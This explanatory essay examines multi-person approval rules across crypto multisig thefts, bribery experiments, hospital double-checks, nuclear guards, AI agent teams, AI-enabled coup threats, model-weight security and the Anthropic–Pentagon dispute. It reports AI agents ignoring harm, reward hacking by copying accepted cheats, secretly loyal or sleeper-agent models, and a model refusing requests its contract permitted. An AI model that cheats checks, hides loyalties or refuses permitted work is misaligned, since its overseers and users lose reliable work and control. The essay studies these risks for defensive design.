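An approval that never expires lets an attacker collect signatures one at a time and choose when to use them. *Durable nonces*, a page in Solana's documentation, explains that a signed transaction normally expires after 150 processing intervals, called slots, which take a minute or two in total. An optional feature called a durable nonce removes this limit so that people can sign on an offline computer and submit the transaction later. Drift's attackers used it to store approvals until they were ready.

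The expiry period has to give honest approvers enough time to reply. Suppose, as before, that five people reply independently and take ten minutes on average. Under a three-of-five rule, enough approvals would arrive within 90 seconds only 2% of the time, but within half an hour 99.9% of the time. Even a half-hour limit would have forced Drift's attackers to mislead two signers within the same 30 minutes, whereas they had been able to keep approvals for days. If they had managed that, the limit would not have stopped them, because the approvals would have taken effect immediately.

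The security company OtterSec (2025) had pointed out the value of expiry more than a year before the Drift theft. It advised Solana users to make sure no signer had a durable nonce account, and then to sign one at a time. After each signature, the group should wait two minutes and check for unexpected transactions before the next person signs. If an infected computer had secretly obtained a signature for something else, that signature would either show up in the check or expire before the attacker could obtain another. For a group of three, this adds about six minutes, which is acceptable for moving money but would use up all the time a president may have to respond to a missile warning.

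Solana's developers are considering whether to abolish approvals that do not expire. EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026) describes a draft proposal of 5 November that would require every transaction to refer to a recent point on the blockchain. Companies that sign offline would have to change how they work. The proposal is good if these companies get a replacement that lets approvers set a deadline of hours or days and cancel before it passes. With a durable nonce, only whoever controls the nonce account can cancel a signature, so a signer who has second thoughts may be unable to withdraw it.

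### Giving approvers independent displays

Each approver must be able to read the instruction without relying on the person who prepared it or on the software the other approvers use. Nexus Mutual recommends that signers decode transactions for themselves and use devices reserved for signing. The device also has to describe the action in terms the approver understands, because even a careful person can't tell from a long string of characters what they are approving.

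One careful member may not be enough, because an attacker can choose whom to ask. Under a two-of-five rule, the attacker needs only two members who rely on a false display. To rule this out, at least four of the five must have and use independent displays. Under a three-of-five rule, three are enough. Under a k-of-n rule, the number is n − k + 1, which is also the number of refusals needed to block an action. A higher threshold therefore gives an attacker fewer ways to avoid the members who check, a benefit that the usual figures for corruption leave out.

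Independent displays would have been the most direct safeguard against what happened at Bybit. They protect less against a false report, such as a mistaken missile warning, because an approver can read the order correctly and still be wrong about the reason for it.

### Protecting the rule that names the approvers

The number of approvals an action really requires is the smallest number needed on any route to it. If a payment takes four approvals but two people can replace the approvers, two people are enough to make the payment. The same applies to changing the threshold, resetting an approver's account or updating the software that counts approvals. For example, nine members of Arbitrum's Security Council could move the stolen ether without its owner's key because they could rewrite the software that checked for that key.

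Changing the approvers should therefore require at least as many approvals as their most dangerous action, followed by a timelock. Shortening or removing the timelock should require the same approvals and delay. Drift removed its timelock five days before the theft. If that removal had been delayed by a week, the attackers would have had to hold their approvals for longer or act while others could still intervene.

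These precautions can delay urgent changes. Suppose a company bars any approver from voting for a week after recovering a lost key, so that the real owner has time to notice a false request. If two members of a three-of-five group lose their keys together, the other three must all agree. If each approver is reachable 80% of the time, the chance of a false refusal rises from 5.8% to 49% for that week. A three-of-seven group that lost two members would still have five, and its risk would be 5.8%. An organisation that wants slow, safe account recovery therefore needs more approvers than it would otherwise appoint.

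## Whether a second approver really checks

An approver with a separate key and an independent display can still sign without looking. An approval is informative only if the approver would probably have refused a bad request. Suppose an approver approves 95% of good requests and 10% of bad ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the request is good by 95 ÷ 10, or 9.5. If the approver instead approves 99% of good requests and 90% of bad ones, each approval multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Both approvals would look the same in a log, so telling them apart requires studying how approvers behave.

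### Bribing two officials instead of one

Organisations that use a two-person rule to prevent corruption often call it the "four-eyes principle". Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich.

One player could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. If the official refused, two-thirds of the tripled sum went to the public. An official who accepted could either spend 4 units on a favour that earned the briber 16 units and cost the public 24, or keep the money and do nothing. "The public" meant other participants or, in some sessions, the charity Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

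Some bribers faced one official and others faced two, who had to agree. If the two disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. Without agreement the briber got no favour, so either official could block the deal.

In Schikora's bribery experiment, 25% of possible deals succeeded with one official. With two officials, 42% succeeded when they split the bribe and 47% when each received the full amount. If each official had independently agreed 25% of the time, about 6% would have succeeded. Schikora read the officials' messages and concluded that arguments about profit had displaced concern for the public. Pairs were also more likely than single officials to reward large bribes, which gave the briber a reason to keep paying.

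The result is less damning than it looks. A deal also counted as a failure if the official kept the bribe and did nothing, so officials acting alone may have been less likely to return the favour rather than more honest. Nobody could get caught, although the 4-unit cost of the favour was meant to represent that risk. The figure for split bribes comes from only 12 groups.

Other experiments have found effects in both directions. In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) counts two that found more corruption with two officials and one that found less. Horten also found no significant difference between pairs who could talk to each other and pairs who could not, so keeping approvers apart may not solve the problem.

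Both of Schikora's officials profited from the deal, and a second person with different incentives may behave differently. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when they added a monitor who might detect, report and penalise it, which they attribute to people expecting the monitor to expose them. The two experiments differ too much to compare the size of their effects, but together they suggest that what the second person stands to gain matters more than whether there is a second person.

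### Double-checking medicines

Bribery experiments test whether approvers are honest. Hospitals offer evidence on whether honest approvers notice mistakes, because many require two nurses to check the patient and the dose before giving a high-risk medicine.

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse gives the answer and asks for confirmation. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, warns that both are called double-checking, so a completed form does not show that anyone checked independently.

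The best-known comparison found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, according to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. That is a reduction of 29%, or one fewer error for about every 1,160 medicines. If the second nurse had caught 90% of the errors that single-checking missed, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small improvement mattered to patients.

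Koyama and colleagues later reviewed the research and found too little evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* explains that most of the comparative studies either did not define an independent check or did not measure how often nurses carried one out. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* takes the review to mean that double-checking, as nurses do it, does not work. That goes too far, because a lack of good evidence does not show that double-checking fails. Still, the review gives reason not to assume that a second signature is worth having.

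Observational work since then has had mixed results. In the intensive care study, doses were missing from 11 of the 260 prescriptions that staff had double-checked, a risk 30% lower than without the check. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. Because the audit included only cases where an error had occurred, it cannot show how many errors the checks prevented.

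*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Eight of the 30 units where a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug reported at least five errors a year, as did nine of the 24 units with no such check. That difference could easily be chance. The units that checked only high-risk drugs did worst, with 24 out of 35 reporting that many errors. It seems unlikely that checking some drugs is more dangerous than checking none. A likelier explanation is that these units were busier or more willing to record their mistakes, so surveys like this can prove little.

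One problem is that people skip the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted errors and hazards, the typical participant dealt with six of the eight but completed only one of the double-check's seven steps. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other step. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists the usual obstacles on real wards as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

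### Scott Sagan's argument against adding guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks an extra safeguard can do harm. He wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American officials were rushing to put more guards around nuclear sites. He argued that more guards could make the sites less secure through shirking, overconfidence and failures with a common cause.

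A safeguard can itself be a common cause of failure. Adding engines to an aircraft makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells Sagan's nuclear example, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying nearby so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. One of these bombers crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a nuclear war.

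An added guard may also be an attacker. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) describe how officials strengthened security at the home of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi after death threats in 1984. On 31 October, two of her bodyguards, a long-serving favourite and a new arrival, conspired to kill her. In one database Bunn and Sagan cite, guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

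Shirking means that people make less effort because they expect others to do the work. If each of n guards independently has probability e of stopping an attack, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − (1 − e)^n, the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse.

Sagan illustrated the danger with a model in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's conclusion depends on this assumption. If each new guard instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, the results are very different.

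| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently do not think six guards are useless. But he admits that nobody has the data to tell which curve is right.

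The same formula applies to approvers if each can veto a bad request. If one person alone would catch 75% of bad requests, two people who each catch just over 50% will together catch more, so the first can become much less careful when a colleague joins without making the check worse. If the first person would have caught 90% alone, each of the two has to catch more than 68%. Shirking therefore does the most harm where a single approver would have been very careful, as the person solely responsible for a nuclear launch might be. Even under Sagan's pessimistic assumption, adding a second guard improves security, which starts to fall only when a third is added.

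Overconfidence arises when people take more risks because they feel protected. A hospital might let tired staff prepare medicines because a second nurse will check the medicines, or a company might allow larger payments because two managers must sign. John Carroll, one of those who replied to Sagan, considered this false sense of safety the most important effect of redundancy.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three effects. Common causes made security fall as the number of guards grew, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself but left the system with little margin when a guard turned traitor. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers' ability to supervise guards stayed fixed while the guard force grew, so the simulation shows the danger of adding people faster than anyone can vet and supervise them. Bunn cites interviews suggesting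 that this happened at some American nuclear power plants, where guards worked longer hours and managers lowered their standards for new recruits.

Bunn also replies that a bigger group has advantages. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, but they are more likely to stay if they have enough colleagues to win. One traitor could be disastrous among five guards but might make little difference among twenty. A very small team also can't spare two people for every critical task, so it may need more staff before it can have a two-person rule. *Beyond Normal Accidents* responds to a similar argument about complex technology. It accepts that redundant safety devices can cause accidents, and mentions a near meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, but objects that redundancy is only one way to make a system safer.

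In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a transcript from Stanford's security centre, Sagan later said that his exchange with Bunn had been theoretical and had made them both realise how little good evidence there was on insider threats. His argument shows how an extra approver could make things worse, but not how often that happens.

### AI systems as approvers

An AI system is an attractive extra approver because it can read every request in full, at any hour, without getting tired. But teams of AI agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves) have some of the same weaknesses as teams of people.

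*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

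With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

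The main cause seems to be diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The connection was much weaker on the news task.

Some teams had to get a reviewer's approval for each part of the program before finishing it. Srinivasan and colleagues tried using separate reviewers, fellow coders and the manager as approvers, and also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

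The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but left one model eight points short on the news task. The safety lead helped mainly by getting agents to test the program and fix the problems they found, while the written requirements seem to have made agents more cautious in general.

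Of the study's findings, the reviewers' failure is the closest parallel to formal approval. A reviewer can correctly approve each of eight parts and still miss that together they will send sick patients home. An approver therefore needs to judge the final action, and someone must be assigned to review the whole. But the study covers only Anthropic's models, and every agent in a team ran on the same model, so it does not show whether a reviewer running on a different model from the rest of the team would have done better.

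Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how one agent's accepted violation affects other agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

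In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, however, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one went on to cheat. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat is not enough once others have seen it. The result is more encouraging for an approval rule, because if every submission had needed the reviewer's consent, the reviewer would presumably have blocked most of the later cheats too. The reviewer ran on the same model as the workers, so in this case seeing the code and having a different job were enough to make it an effective check.

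The greater danger is a violation that somebody approves by mistake. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in another. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. After an honest agent warned the team, the cheating rate was 20% if the cheat carried no label, but 82% if the system had already accepted it.

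The agents that copied were submitting work, and Vaid did not test whether approvers also copy one another. It would still be prudent to keep AI approvers from seeing each other's votes, or a list of past approvals, until they have voted. The choice of model matters too, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

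### Making a second approval informative

An approver needs evidence that did not come from the requester, and the signers at Bybit had none. When two nurses check a medicine, the second could write down a dose before seeing the first nurse's answer. This takes longer, so a hospital might reserve it for the few drugs where a mistake could kill. An approver who has time only to confirm someone else's answer adds little, as would an official who joined a president's 30-second briefing on a missile attack.

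Approvers also need separate incentives. Schikora's officials shared the profits, much like two managers whose bonuses depend on the same sale. Threats can align people as effectively as money. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to open the vault together. Bunn and Sagan report that the thieves kidnapped both managers' families. Requiring an approver from another city would have made this harder, because the thieves would have had to hold families in two cities at once.

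Refusing must not harm the approver too much. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), leaders could check whether their subordinates had reported their results honestly. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and entrusted them with more money afterwards. This held when the cheating also benefited the leader, but not when it harmed the leader. An approver who checks carefully may therefore lose goodwill when colleagues stand to gain together.

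US Army major Nidal Hasan, who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, had received only positive evaluations despite very poor work and open support for suicide bombers. Bunn and Sagan explain that the army was short of officers at his level, which discouraged bad reviews, and that removing one required a long and cumbersome procedure. An organisation can make it easier for approvers to refuse a request by withholding their names from the requester and by putting someone outside the requester's chain of command in charge of the approvers' careers.

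An organisation can also measure whether its approvers check requests. Bunn recommends using mock attacks to study guards, but notes that these tests may hide shirking because the guards know when one is under way. Unannounced false requests would avoid this problem, provided another safeguard stopped any that an approver let through. The organisation would need to send many of them, because an approver who wrongly accepts 14% of bad requests still has about a 5% chance of refusing 20 in a row.

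## Whether the rule can bind those who control advanced AI

An organisation can test its approvers and protect their careers only if its leaders want it to. Those leaders usually choose the approvers and can dismiss them. This could matter most with advanced AI, because a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company might one day use the technology to take over a country with almost no help.

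### Why coups have needed cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Their ability to refuse is an informal kind of distributed authorization, although no rule sets how many of them must cooperate.

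An army's ability to block a coup by withholding cooperation has a weakness that a formal threshold does not. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the army supports them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. Silence is in effect a refusal under a k-of-n rule, but in a coup it helps the plotters, so a small part of the army can defeat the rest.

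The new rulers still need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many people in the rest of society were dissatisfied with it.

AI that could replace soldiers, officials and workers would remove these checks. It would also make any remaining refusals less independent, because many copies of one model are close to being a single approver. Suppose plotters need ten of an army's twenty battalions, and each commander has a 20% chance of joining them. If the commanders decide independently, the plot has about a 0.3% chance of success. If robots running one AI model replace all twenty battalions, and that model has a 20% chance of accepting the order, the plot's chance of success rises to 20%. Real commanders watch one another, so the 0.3% figure is probably too low.

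One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is AI openly loyal to an institution's leader, meaning its developers have trained it to put that person's orders first. A president, as commander-in-chief, might insist on this for military robots. In one of the report's scenarios, developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which should prevail when the two conflict. The threat of war adds to the pressure to deploy them quickly. Davidson thinks current American law might allow robots that simply obey the president.

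Secret loyalty is another problem. A chief executive could order AI researchers to build a hidden allegiance into the company's next model, which would then build it into later ones, including those that run military equipment. Researchers have already made simple "sleeper agents", models whose goal stays hidden until they can act on it. Auditors might miss a more sophisticated hidden loyalty, especially if the company's AI was much better than their own.

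The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep for themselves the systems best at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a chief executive could demand to use them without monitoring. If AI took over the research, few employees would be left to notice such use.

The three can reinforce one another. For example, an openly loyal AI workforce would not object to building secret loyalties into its successors. But the argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts in these fields, and both kinds of loyalty become most dangerous only after armies or governments have deployed the systems widely.

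### Which remedies amount to joint approval

Many of Forethought's remedies, such as audits and whistleblower protections, help people discover a plot but don't give them a veto. Others would require several people's consent.

The report suggests two arrangements for autonomous weapons. In the first, each lower-level officer commands a small group of weapons, so a general can use a large force only through those officers. In the second, a large force can act as a single unit, but several people must approve its orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvers, and perhaps a court would have a veto.

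Dividing the weapons among officers works only if each share is small enough. Davidson told AXRP that a coup might succeed if 10% of military systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing. Any two officers could reach that figure if twenty each commanded 5% of the force, but it would take ten if a hundred each commanded 1%. Joint approval of large operations avoids this problem but takes longer, so an army would also need a rule for attacks that come too quickly for joint approval.

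Forethought proposes that models used inside AI companies could refuse to help with research that might produce secret loyalties unless several named people sign off. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more signatures. Several people would review all the code used in development, and different human teams would control different stages, even after AI could do all the work.

The report also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company could subvert every system. Those suppliers would not be separate trust domains if they all relied on one company's AI to design their products.

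### Whether leaders could remove the safeguards

Anyone powerful enough to stage a coup may also be able to abolish the approval rule first. Forethought acknowledges this risk but offers several replies.

The most convincing argument that the rule can bind leaders is that many of them may be opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend months dismantling safeguards to get the chance. A safeguard can stop such a leader even if it could not survive a determined attack. Removing the safeguard would also take power away from other people, who might resist.

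Forethought hopes that powerful people will agree to limits now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. That reasoning is less persuasive to a sitting president or the head of the leading AI company, who already has a good idea who it might be. Forethought also argues that a government cannot change an AI supplier's contract terms on its own. That is true in law, but a government can put great pressure on a supplier to change them, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

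It is also hard to decide which orders an AI system should refuse. Training it to obey the law does not settle what it should do when officials disagree about what the law requires. Forethought considers having AI follow the rulings of a committee, but warns that the committee could then stage a coup itself. If the systems interpret the law for themselves, someone may find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing them beforehand on a vast range of unlikely cases. This would help, but plotters would look for cases the testers had missed.

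Sharing powerful AI more widely could also let terrorists or hostile states obtain it. Forethought therefore recommends giving access to the most dangerous capabilities to several trusted parties, such as auditors and different branches of government, rather than to one person or to everyone.

### Actions that should need more than one person

These risks point to four kinds of action that nobody in an AI company should be able to take alone.

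| Action | What one person could do with it | Whether others could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Run the model privately or give it to someone else | No |
| Changing a model's goals or instructions | Build in a secret loyalty | Only if they noticed, and it might already have spread to later models |
| Removing safeguards | Use the model for hacking or weapons design | They could restore the safeguards but not reverse the harm |
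| Starting a large internal deployment | Put a huge AI workforce to work on a private project | They could stop it if they found out in time |

Changing a model is the hardest of these to control, because researchers do it all the time. Forethought points out that any fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) could produce a model that breaks its original rules. Suppose a company's researchers start 300 fine-tuning runs a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. Having a second person review every run would take 50 hours a day, and the reviewers would soon start approving runs without looking. It would be better to log the small runs, check a sample of them, and require joint approval only for large runs and for models that many people will use.

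### What the SL5 draft asks for

The draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), by Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on protecting model weights. SL5 is the highest of five levels that the research organisation RAND set out in 2024 in *Securing AI Model Weights*. A company at this level could plausibly resist an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

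The draft's dual-authorization rule is partly a response to the limits of background checks, since a private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. The draft suggests enforcing the rule by splitting a cryptographic secret between people or by using software that waits for several approvals. It also requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected systems.

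The weights would stay in isolated enclaves, where only tested and signed code could run. A physical limit would restrict how fast data could leave, and it would not depend on people who could be bribed or deceived. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the connection carried one megabyte a second, copying them out would take more than 11 days. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted disks, which would give the people guarding the disks more responsibility.

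The draft is more permissive outside the enclaves, where AI systems could write and run research experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code. This keeps research fast, but the results could influence how the company builds its next model. Approving every operation on the weights would therefore not guarantee that a human had checked every idea used to produce them.

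Companies do not yet work this way. Thiergart and colleagues write that some of their requirements depart significantly from standard practice, and they want companies to have the option of meeting them by 2028 or 2029. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer as contributors, though this does not imply that either endorses the whole draft. Anthropic had already announced in May 2025 that it was introducing two-party authorization for access to model weights, among other security measures, with Claude Opus 4.

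### A rogue employee and a chief executive

Two-party authorization protects well against a rogue employee, but much less well against a chief executive who can choose the second approver.

Suppose a chief executive wants two approvers to agree to something improper, and each employee has an independent 20% chance of agreeing. Two fixed approvers would both agree 4% of the time. If the chief executive could replace anyone who refused and try up to ten people in all, the chance of finding two who agreed would be 62%. President Richard Nixon did something similar in 1973 to remove the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused to dismiss the prosecutor and left office, and the next official in line dismissed him. Their departures did at least alert the public, which is one advantage of having approvers whom a leader must remove openly.

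The SL5 draft does not solve this problem, because the company still chooses which actions need two people, and its own chief security officer or site security manager certifies its secure facilities.

Forethought wants security to be "robust to even the most senior insiders". This requires at least one approver whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as a representative of an independent board or an outside auditor. That person's consent must also be technically necessary. If the chief executive could order an engineer to switch off the check, the chief executive and one obedient engineer would be enough to bypass it. Once AI had replaced the engineers, the chief executive might be able to do so alone.

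The report also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model and storing it in several safe places. Anyone who held a copy could later detect a change to the weights, even one the chief executive had ordered. But the fingerprint would not reveal a secret loyalty already there when the company took it.

A government could provide the outside approver. This would make it harder for a company's leaders to misuse AI, but it would not restrain the government's own leaders. Forethought therefore recommends contracts that give each side enough bargaining power to veto the other's most dangerous projects. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed a much narrower version of this idea.

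### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

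On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave them three days to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide services without the restrictions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

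The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not be able to limit lawful military operations. In an official memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael accused Anthropic of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer who supported the government in court argues that the supplier of a critical system creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

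Anthropic replied that it was setting limits on its product and not second-guessing commanders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. He acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

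The California court found that the limits on Claude's use were purely contractual, so they did not make Anthropic a full approver. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had deployed it. If officers had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, the contract alone would not have stopped them. Requiring officers to phone Anthropic for an exception would have been closer to a veto, but officers who ignored the requirement would still have had a working model.

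Training is a more serious form of control, because a model may refuse a request even if the contract allows it. In the best-documented case among government users, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met such refusals while using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A supplier that trains refusals into a model before delivery decides in advance which requests are likely to fail, although it does not approve each action.

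### Why two courts disagreed

The two designations led to separate cases, and the courts reached opposite results. The table compares the California order with the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage or subversion of a national security system | Sabotage of a product or otherwise manipulating it |
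| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The Northern District of California did not believe the government feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for companies essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work. The court also noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before deployment, and that nothing in the record explained why these tests were inadequate.

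The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to Anthropic's control over training. It concluded that building restrictions into Claude could count as manipulating the product, and that the dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter under this law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as covering changes made without bad intent.

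The result surprised some observers. After the May hearing, Courthouse News reported that the panel seemed critical of the government's claim that Anthropic held an "operational veto" through a "remote kill switch". The government later abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate deployed models. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

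The law firm worries about how far this reasoning could go, and asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection. That is a good reason to distinguish a supplier that openly refuses to sell something from one that might secretly change what it has sold. The customer can plan around an open refusal, but a secret change could cause a system to fail in battle.

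The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. It allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

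### Whether a supplier should be the second approver

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not give suppliers a lasting veto, because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. The California court agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose another company, and Hegseth had said there were many. If four companies could each do the work, the Pentagon would need approval from only one of the four. If each had an independent 50% chance of insisting on a particular limit, all four would insist only about 6% of the time.

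This creates a conflict between two of Forethought's recommendations. Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to seize control through a secret loyalty, but it also makes it easier for the government to replace a supplier that objects to its actions. A law that imposed the same limits on every supplier would remove the conflict. It would also answer the complaint that unelected executives were deciding how the military may fight, since Congress would set the limits.

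Until there is such a law, a supplier's refusal can still delay a dangerous project, make the disagreement public and force officials to defend their plans. Refusing can also be expensive. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) describes an earlier ruling in the dispute, in which the D.C. Circuit acknowledged evidence that Anthropic was losing customers and stood to lose billions in revenue. A smaller company might have given in, so Forethought is too optimistic if it expects contract terms to hold without support from courts or lawmakers.

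A supplier should not have a veto over individual operations. Its staff would have to judge a military emergency in minutes with little of the evidence, and an enemy could disrupt the operation by cutting the telephone line. A veto would also give the company's leaders the hidden influence over the armed forces that Forethought fears. The supplier and the customer can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on limits in advance that the customer can test before deployment.

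### Who may order a halt

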